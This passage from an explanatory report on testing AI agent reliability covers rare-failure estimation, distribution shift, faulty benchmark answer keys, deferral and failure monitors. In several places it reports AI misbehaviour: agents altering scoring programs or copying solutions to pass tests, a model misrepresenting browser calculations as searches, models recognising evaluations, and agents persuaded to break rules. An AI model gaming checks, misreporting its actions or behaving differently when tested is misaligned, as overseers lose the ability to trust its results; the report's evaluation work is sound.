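Fitting a better curve can't fix the third problem. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially dangerous kind. A set of 44 test prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time. If scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can be accurate.

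### Training models to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During further training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They allow an adjustment only where it would lower a task's risk score, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without this rule and with a fixed split, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest chance of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%.

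In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, the new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so typical errors shrank by a factor of almost 8. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well. After a simple correction to both forecasts, the reduction was a factor of 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

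After the first attempt on real user prompts, the models answered ordinary questions mostly with strings of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

This seems useful for a developer who must make the same kind of forecast many times. But the training sets included the rare kinds of task that appeared in the tests, so the results don't show that a model would become predictable on kinds of input its developer never thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. They checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies in the password game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model in none.

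### Rare replies to a single request

The methods so far mainly look for risky requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes one request and estimates how often the model gives a harmful reply to it.

They first show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests a model would answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models and sampled one reply to each request, then another 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the first try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For the model that did best, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

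Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a second model that gives harmful ones more often, and weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the second model's. If the second model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

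The weights can vary greatly, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words or word fragments. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the weight changes by a factor of about 130. The second model therefore has to stay close to the original while failing more often.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates these two requirements. If a share r of the second model's replies are failures, the squared relative error of an estimate from N replies is

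(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how unevenly the second model has amplified the different ways of failing. If half of its replies are failures and D is zero, 100 replies are enough for a 10% error. With the original model, r is the failure probability itself and D is zero, which gives the ten million episodes from the start of this section. If the second model finds one kind of failure easily and almost never produces another, D can be so large that the method loses its advantage.

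### How well the estimates check out

Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling estimates with the frequencies in 10,000 ordinary replies. The two generally agreed, although importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The researchers report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of containing such a failure. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in replies to harmless questions, and the gains were largest where these were rarest.

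The comparison is less convincing for the rarest failures, because the reference figures are uncertain. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 replies will contain none. The researchers excluded requests that produced no failures, so for the remaining requests with this failure probability, the reference figure is on average almost 60% too high.

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as particular word fragments appearing. They tested over 300 events on two small models, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the training of the second model. With 128 replies per estimate, 95% of the estimates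 for a typical event rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Estimates this rough can still distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. But the tested events were short and well defined, and it is still unknown whether the method works as well for an agent's harmful actions over a long task.

Grading errors matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose a language model grades the replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. An agent that never fails will then appear to fail once in 1,000 tries. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore requires carefully checking the flagged replies, and also checking a sample of the replies the grader passed for missed failures.

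A precise estimate for one request may also be of little use in predicting the result for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

The researchers then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But if they split the rewordings at random, as they seem to have done, almost every request had versions in both groups. In that case, the result is evidence only about new wordings of familiar requests.

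### What each method assumes

The methods make different assumptions about failures that nobody has seen:

| Method | What it needs | Assumption about unseen failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Very many episodes | They occur as often in the test distribution as in use |
| Importance sampling over contexts | A prediction of which contexts are risky | They don't hide in contexts that the predictor rates as safe |
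| Sampling in steps | A graded measure of severity | Small changes to milder failures can lead to them |
| Forecasting from near misses | A failure probability for each test request | They continue the trend of the highest scores |
| Importance sampling over replies | A second model that fails more often, and both models' probabilities for each text | The second model produces every important kind |

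Like random testing, the other four methods assume that the test distribution matches use, and each adds an assumption of its own. A method's results cannot confirm the assumptions it relies on. Yang and colleagues write that the weights seen during training "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", and neither can the gift-card tests that missed the forged invoices.

The shop can't use importance sampling over replies if its supplier doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. It can still test more of the requests it believes are risky and weight the results. It can also run each request many times and forecast from the near misses, though running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 episodes. Jones and colleagues point out that testers can save effort by stopping early on requests that clearly aren't among the riskiest.

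Evaluators should run some ordinary random tests alongside any of these methods, because the results put an upper bound on how common a missed kind of failure can be. If the shop runs 10,000 random requests and finds no failures outside the region it expected, it can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than about three requests in 10,000. That bound is still 30 times the rate of one in 100,000 that the shop hoped to establish. To rule out missed failures at that rate by testing alone, it would need 300,000 random requests with no such failures. With fewer, its claim depends on having correctly judged where the agent fails.

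## When test results do not carry over to use

Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent on 2,995 requests drawn at random and seen no failures. The 95% bound of one failure in 1,000 applies to future customers only if the agent, the contexts and the scoring in the tests match those in use.

A small mismatch between tests and use can matter more than sampling error. If tests bound an agent's failure rate at 0.1%, but 1% of episodes in use differ from the tests and the agent fails in all of those, its failure rate could be 1.1%, eleven times the bound. A shop that tolerates a 5% failure rate would hardly notice the difference, but stricter claims require a closer match.

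### When the customers change

Distribution shift is a difference between the contexts an agent was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. In the simplest case, only the proportions of different types of request change. Suppose a shop's agent fails on 1% of parcel requests and 10% of furniture disputes. If furniture disputes grow from 2% to 20% of requests, the average failure rate rises from about 1.2% to 2.8%. The shop can calculate this without new tests, provided the old ones included enough furniture disputes to measure the 10% rate. Even without separate failure rates, the average can't rise by more than the share of requests that shifted from one type to the other, here 18 percentage points.

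Reweighting doesn't help if the right action changes. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, an agent that learned the old period from examples will approve requests it should now refuse. The requests look the same as before, but the answer key is out of date.

Customers may also adapt to the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 of the airline tasks from τ-bench in which the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the rules forbid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores on the benchmark, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules about four times as often. If customers learned that persistence works, the two agents' performance would diverge.

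### Simulated robots and real ones

Real robot trials are slow, and someone has to reset the scene after each one, so developers do much of their testing in simulators. Simulators only approximate how objects slide and bend, the camera images, and how long a command takes to reach the motors. A small error can also carry the robot into positions its training never covered. Agia lists distribution shift and compounding errors among the main reasons capable robot policies become unreliable in use.

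A simulator can get success rates wrong and still be useful for choosing between policies. If three policies succeed 40%, 55% and 70% of the time in simulation but 20%, 30% and 45% in reality, the simulator still ranks them correctly. Google's Gemini Robotics team tested a video-generating model as a simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks, and report that it predicted the versions' relative performance accurately. An accurate ranking helps a developer pick a version, but even the best version may not be good enough to use.

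A few real trials can correct the simulated success rate. The evaluator runs many simulated episodes, then repeats a random sample of them on the real robot from matching starting conditions. With N simulated episodes and n pairs, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ (simulated successes ÷ N) + (real successes − simulated successes in the pairs) ÷ n

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated episodes. In another 100 episodes, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 82 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. Subtracting this difference of 12 percentage points from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 68%.

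How much this saves depends on how closely simulated and real results match on individual episodes. If the correlation between paired results is ρ, and simulated episodes can be run without limit, the best version of the method reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them, and a correlation of 0.9 saves about four fifths. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to two learned policies in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and report saving 20% to 25% of the real trials, which is useful but still leaves most of the trials to be run on the real robot.

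The correction is also only as representative as the pairs. A hundred pairs run in a tidy laboratory correct the simulator's results to match that laboratory, which may differ from a customer's kitchen. Even if the simulated and real outcomes agree in every pair, they could still disagree in up to 3% of episodes, by the same rule of three as before, so a hundred pairs can't support a claim about failures rarer than that.

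### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a new language model on contexts taken from real use instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a language model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

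They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about its tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
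| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

The method was best at predicting large changes. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test prompts, which were chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. But across all 20 behaviours, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The researchers fixed those forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They made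 the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the customers had changed, so any difference from its real record must come from the replay. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers had run the model on different software from that used to serve users, and say they have since fixed this. Using older conversations reduced accuracy somewhat. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with public chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ones.

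The close match between forecasts and outcomes is not evidence that the grading is right. If the grader misses some kind of misbehaviour, it misses it both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate. The study also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which for the shop would exclude every photographed receipt.

Replaying conversations has the same difficulty with rare failures as any random testing, as Eshra and colleagues note. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A behaviour has to occur about once in 35,000 replies to be nearly certain of appearing that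 often.

The shop could replay last month's messages to a new agent connected to a copy of its order records, but the method simulates only one reply at a time, and a refund usually takes several. The researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but they tested this in ordinary chats, where a wrong reply doesn't move money. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. When that model had records of the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a few other aids, a detector mistook the imitation for the real run in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6%. This shows that the replay looks realistic, but an accurate forecast needs more than realism.

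A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could identify almost every run from conventional evaluations as a test.

### Wrong answer keys

No reliability figure is more accurate than the scoring behind it. If 2% of the answers in a test are wrong, a perfect agent scores about 98%. More generally, let w be the share of correct episodes that the scoring marks as failures, and m the share of failures that it passes. An agent with a true failure rate f then has an observed failure rate of

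f(1 − m) + (1 − f)w

The shop could subtract the error if it knew w exactly. But if it knows only that w is between 1% and 3%, and that the scoring misses no failures, an observed failure rate of 3% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 2%. The shop can narrow that range by rechecking the apparent failures, but not by running more episodes.

Published benchmarks often have much worse answer keys than this. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 faulty tasks among the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of that list and found errors in 25. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When these 25 tasks were removed, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must have averaged only about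 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which roughly halved their measured reliability.

Such an audit is better at finding answer keys that reject correct answers than keys that accept wrong ones. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and that the more capable agents failed relatively often. This is a sensible way to find the first kind of error, but a key that accepts wrong answers makes a task look easy. *Veritas* (2026) found the second kind in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the scoring can't distinguish it from doing nothing.

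Wrong answer keys distort other measures too. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' measured calibration in particular, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning its problems or solutions had leaked into models' training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. The tasks come from real software projects, and many are too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

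If 30% of a test's tasks are broken and nobody knows which, an agent that passes 60% of all the tasks could have passed anywhere from 43% to 86% of the sound ones. The rate is 43% if the agent passed every broken task and 86% if it failed them all.

An answer key can also be correct by a standard that users don't share. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Similarly, the shop's agent could pass a test by paying the right amount, even if it insulted the customer.

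### How to count cheating

An agent can also pass a test without solving its problems, as some did by finding GAIA's answers. According to The Decoder, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes. Kirgis and colleagues list other cases in which agents altered the scoring program so that it reported success.

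An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose that on 100 long tasks an agent succeeds honestly on 40, fails 30, and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR's time horizons magnify these differences because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. On a curve as flat as the one fitted earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, raising the success rate from 40% to 70% at every task length would make the 50% horizon more than four times as long. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR says the estimates are not robust.

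Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do in practice. We agree as far as the shop's decision is concerned, so we would count cheating as failure, even though finding an unexpected route to success arguably shows ability. This score may understate what the agent can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut had been closed. But an agent that tampers with its scoring program may also tamper with the shop's records, so the shop should report how often the agent cheats as a separate result.

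### Whether it is still the same agent

An agent may behave differently after an update, as DPD's chatbot did. The software around it can also change. Rabanser and colleagues mention databases that move and tools whose data formats change, and they recommend repeating tests over time because reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

Behaviour can change considerably even between successive models from one company. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of 11 of the 20 misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied even more over the weeks while a single model was in use, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The old model's record is therefore a reasonable first guess about the new one, but any particular behaviour may have changed.

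The shop can reuse its test requests and checked answers after an update if the new model hasn't trained on them, but it can't reuse the old results. Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the $100 payment limit, can also remain valid, unless the update gives the agent another way to pay, such as a tool that issues store vouchers.

The shop can also carry over part of the old result by comparing the two agents. On any request, the new agent can fail only if the old one fails or the two act differently. If f is the old agent's failure rate and d is the share of requests on which they differ, then

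new failure rate ≤ f + d

Measuring d, the rate at which the two agents act differently, does not require knowing the right answers. Suppose the old agent had no failures in 2,995 tests, which puts its failure rate f below 0.1%, and the two agents then act identically on another 2,995 requests, which puts d below 0.1%. The new agent's failure rate is then below 0.2%, the sum of the two bounds, with at least 90% confidence because each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. This assumes that the old agent's bound still holds for current customers. It also requires that "identically" cover both what the agents tell customers and what they pay.

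The agents will differ on some requests, and a person can check just those. If they differ on 40, and the new agent is right on 25 and the old one on 15, the new agent makes ten fewer mistakes overall. The shop should still look closely at the 15 requests that got worse, since they may all be of one kind. It should start with actions that change something, such as payments and cancellations. Cuadron and colleagues found that on the airline tasks, each additional deviation in such an action cut the odds of success by up to 92%. A cut that large would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%.

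Regulators of medical software have had to decide which updates need a new review. Under a law passed in 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a product. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a second brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make that change without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The plan would not cover using the program to look for a different disease.

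The shop could write a similar plan for its agent, stating which changes it expects, which tests must follow each one, and what result would make the shop return to the old version. It also needs fresh test requests over time. If the shop tries 20 updates that are all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The shop also needs to know when the agent has changed, so it should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and for notice before that version is withdrawn.

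## Whether an agent can recognise the limits of its competence

Tests show the shop how often its agent fails, but not whether it will fail on a new request. If the agent can estimate how likely it is to fail on that request, it can defer, which means handing the request to the staff instead of acting.

Suppose agent E would get 100 of every 1,000 refunds wrong but defers on 98 of those, while agent F gets only 10 wrong but never defers. E then makes two wrong payments per 1,000 refunds, compared with F's ten. E is worse at judging refunds but safer to connect to the payment system, as long as it defers before the money leaves and staff can handle the cases it hands over.

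### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed success rate, and it discriminates if it separates successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of requests and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose when to let it act, because every request gets the same figure. Another agent might report 99% on every request it gets right and 98% on every one it gets wrong. If it fails often, it is badly calibrated, but letting it act only when its confidence is above 98.5% would prevent every failure.

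Deferral therefore depends mainly on discrimination. The shop can use test results to repair poor calibration, by replacing each stated figure with the success rate observed at that figure, but this can't separate requests that had the same figure. Unfortunately, the Princeton tests showed that recent models have improved more consistently in calibration than in discrimination. Calibration still helps the shop weigh the chance of failure against the money at stake.

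Now consider an agent that also succeeds on 70% of requests, but whose confidence varies. Out of 1,000 requests, it reports 95% on 400, 80% on 200, 50% on 200 and 30% on 200, and each figure is accurate. The shop can choose how confident the agent must be before it acts:

| Minimum confidence | Acting rate | Wrong actions | Error rate when acting | Deferred requests it would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
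| 30% | 100% | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 160 | 20% | 60 |
| 80% | 60% | 60 | 10% | 160 |
| 95% | 40% | 20 | 5% | 320 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents 40 wrong actions but sends the staff 200 more requests, 160 of which the agent would have handled correctly. The section "How reliable is reliable enough" covers the drawbacks of deferral. For the agent that always reports 70%, the error rate stays at 30% however many requests the shop withholds from it.

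The acting rate also depends on whether we count steps or whole cases. If an agent acts alone on 90% of steps and its deferrals are independent, it will complete only 59% of five-step cases without a person. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, define the two rates separately and apply them to a company's purchasing records of about 250,000 cases. Their simulated agent defers if a situation is rare in the records, has no clearly usual next step, or involves large sums. Its confidence is the share of past cases in which the usual next step followed. In later records, this figure was within 3.4 percentage points of the agent's accuracy on average. However, an action counted as correct if it matched what happened next in the records, so the company's habitual mistakes would also count as correct.

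The share of decisions that count as rare depends heavily on the cutoff. When Pal and Bhattacharya described each situation in more detail, including the type of item and the money involved, 1.7% of decisions were of a kind that appeared fewer than 50 times in the records, and 12.5% were of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning in which the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it is shown the right answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" answers must also have a limit, which rules out a learner that never gives any other answer.

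"Knows What It Knows" describes an agent that repeatedly crosses a road network and wants the cheapest route. The toll on each road is the sum of up to three fees, whose amounts the agent doesn't know. On its first trip, it pays 3 on roads that charge all three fees and 1 on a road that charges only the first. An ordinary learner might guess that each fee is 1, which fits these data. It would then calculate that the route it took costs 13 and the alternatives cost 14, so it would take the same route forever, even though one of the alternatives actually costs 12.

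A learner that knows what it knows works out what the data imply for every possible set of fees. A road that charges the second and third fees must cost 3 − 1 = 2. The data don't determine the cost of a road that charges only the third fee, so the learner marks that cost as unknown and tries the road, which turns out to be free.

One general method is to keep a list of every rule that fits the answers so far, and to answer only when all of them agree. Suppose a learner must predict whether a fight will break out at a bar with ten regulars, one of whom starts fights while another prevents them. There are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each time the learner says "don't know", it is then told the answer, which eliminates at least one pair. It therefore says "don't know" at most 89 times and predicts every other evening correctly.

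The accuracy guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates the learner considers. For example, if a learner predicting fights in a bar assumes that only one regular starts them, but two do, its remaining rules may all agree on a wrong answer. A learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can also learn very slowly. To learn which of n conditions must all hold, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that isn't may need to answer "don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "don't knows".

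Nobody can list all the rules a language model might have learned and check whether they agree. When the shop's agent writes that it is unsure, that statement is a product of training, like its other output, and is not guaranteed to be accurate. The shop has to test whether these statements predict failures.

### Forecasting success before and during a task

Israelsen and colleagues break an agent's confidence in itself into five indicators, a method they call factorised machine self-confidence. The last column of the table shows what would lower each indicator for the doughnut truck in their example.

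| Indicator | Question | Lower if |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Has the agent turned the user's wishes into the right goals? | The dispatcher's new instructions are ambiguous |
| Model and data | Does its model match the real world? | The model divides roads and time too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Are its planning shortcuts good enough for this task? | It simulates too few possible routes |
| Expected outcome | Are the likely results good enough? | The dispatcher adds a distant stop or shortens the deadline |
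| Past experience | How did it do on similar tasks? | It did badly on the same roads |

Separate indicators are useful because they suggest different remedies. More computing time can improve a poor plan, but it won't help if even the best plan would miss the deadline. But Israelsen and colleagues have so far worked out detailed calculations only for solver quality and expected outcome. The method also suits agents that plan with an explicit model of their task, whereas a typical language-model agent has no separate planner to inspect. The shop could still use the five questions as a checklist.

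An agent can estimate its chance of success by simulating the task many times in a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. If 80 of 100 simulated deliveries arrive on time, its confidence in an on-time delivery is about 80%. A forecast made at the start can go out of date, so the simulated robot in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) compared its observations with its predictions as it drove and repeated the forecast if they differed too much.

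The researchers measure surprise by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters, 30% of one, 8% of two and 2% of three. If the robot sees one crater, the sum is 10%. If it sees two, the sum is 2%, which is below their 5% threshold, so the robot runs a new forecast and may choose another destination.

Over 100 attempts in each condition, when obstacles moved during the trip, robots that repeated their forecasts made significantly more deliveries than robots that forecast only once. The two groups did equally well when the obstacles stayed still. However, the world model was a copy of the simulator that lacked only the obstacles the robot didn't yet know about. A model learned from data would have other errors. For example, if it wrongly predicted that forged receipts are harmless, the shop's agent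 would be confident about paying them and might see nothing surprising afterwards.

### Unfamiliar inputs and erratic behaviour

A simpler monitor compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. But an agent can succeed in unfamiliar situations and fail in familiar ones, as we saw with performance envelopes.

Sentinel, a robot monitor described by Agia, checks how the robot behaves. Many robot policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If the overlapping parts repeatedly differ, the robot is behaving erratically and may be about to hit something. This check can't detect a robot that has stopped moving, because its plans are consistent. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. This second check can be slower,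 because a stalled robot is less urgent than one about to crash.

Together, the two monitors detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. Developers need only successful episodes and a task description to set them up. But the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would detect every failure.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

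Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on the rate of false alarms, however poor the risk score is. Suppose the shop has 99 successful episodes that were not used to train the monitor. It records the highest risk score in each, sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next successful episode resembles these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and setting off a false alarm. For n episodes and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

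The guarantee requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent requests from one operational profile are exchangeable, but a request from the Christmas rush probably isn't exchangeable with 99 requests from October.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms. If the risk score were a random number, the shop would still have 5% false alarms, but it would miss 95% of failures. To limit missed failures, the shop would have to calibrate the threshold on failed episodes. With 19 of them, it could set the threshold at their lowest score, and the next failure would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower, provided it came from the same mix. But if the score separates failures from successes poorly, a threshold that low might also stop nearly every refund that would have succeeded. The guarantee is also an average over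 all requests, so the 5% of good requests that the agent defers could all come from customers with gift cards.

For robots, researchers often vary the threshold during an episode, because the risk score rises and falls even when the robot is succeeding. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets such a threshold from successful episodes on one set of tasks and tests it on others. This is a realistic test, but the new tasks aren't exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer applies and the threshold's reliability has to be judged from the measured results.

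*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) examines how failure detectors perform when conditions change. At every step, the detectors use the numbers inside a robot's policy to estimate the risk that the episode will fail. The researchers compared a standard detector with one also trained and calibrated on cluttered scenes and reworded instructions. They measured each detector's average F1 score over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures detected.

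| Policy | Standard detector | Detector with varied data | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The varied data helped in every row. But with π0 on the real robot, where the tests included new objects, new tasks and different lighting, both detectors scored lower than a baseline that always predicts failure. The comparison is a little unfair, since that baseline scores 0.73 only because about 58% of the episodes failed, and a robot that relied on it would never act. Still, the detectors did badly when conditions had changed, which is when a user most needs a monitor.

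### Handing over to a robot policy

An agent may also have to judge the limits of another system. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots in which a language-model agent plans the task and hands control to a learned policy for delicate steps such as grasping a cup. The policy works reliably only from some starting positions. The paper defines the policy's handoff boundary as the set of observations from which the policy completes a command with probability at least 1 − ε. This set is a performance envelope for starting positions.

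The policy was trained from varied positions close to each object. The agent was given a simple rule: move the gripper 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point, hand over to the policy, and then check the result. In simulation, 91.1% of first handovers took place within 40 mm of the policy's training trajectories, where the policy succeeded in at least 82.2% of separate trials. Another 6.1% took place more than 60 mm away, where it succeeded in 59.1% of trials.

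The comparison system usually handed over the whole task at the start. When its agent corrected the arm and called the policy again, the gripper was on average 80.1 mm from the training trajectories, and only 36.8% of those episodes succeeded. Distance may not fully explain the low success rate, because something had already gone wrong in these episodes. As a better test, the researchers gave the comparison system the same rule without changing its policy, and its success rate rose from 72.0% to 86.0%. With the new policy as well, it reached 98.4%. This can be higher than the success rate of a single handover because the agent checks each result and can try again.

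These results show that an agent can stay within a boundary if someone measures it and describes it in terms the agent can check, but not that the agent or the policy can find the boundary unaided. Fang and colleagues suggest, as future work, a policy that outputs its confidence in each starting position.

### Automated judges

A developer can have another model judge an agent's work instead of relying on the agent's own confidence. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) for policies that carry out recurring computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. They counted a policy as reliable if it succeeded in all three test runs, and compared their automated judges' verdicts with these results on two benchmarks.

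| Benchmark and model | Unreliable policies rejected | Reliable policies accepted | Share of accepted policies that were reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.4% | 11.4% | 41.7% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 92.7% | 22.2% | 69.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.6% | 40.1% | 76.8% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 69.3% | 35.3% | 76.7% |

Suh and colleagues call the judges conservative and say that this makes policies take more effort to build but doesn't make them less reliable. That is fair for their purpose, because a rejection only triggers another round of improvement. The judges look much weaker as a test for release. In the first row, they reject 94% of unreliable policies, yet most of the policies they accept are unreliable, because only 26% of all policies were reliable and the judges reject most of those. In the last row, 72% of all policies were reliable,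 so a developer who accepted every policy would have done almost as well as one who accepted only those that passed.

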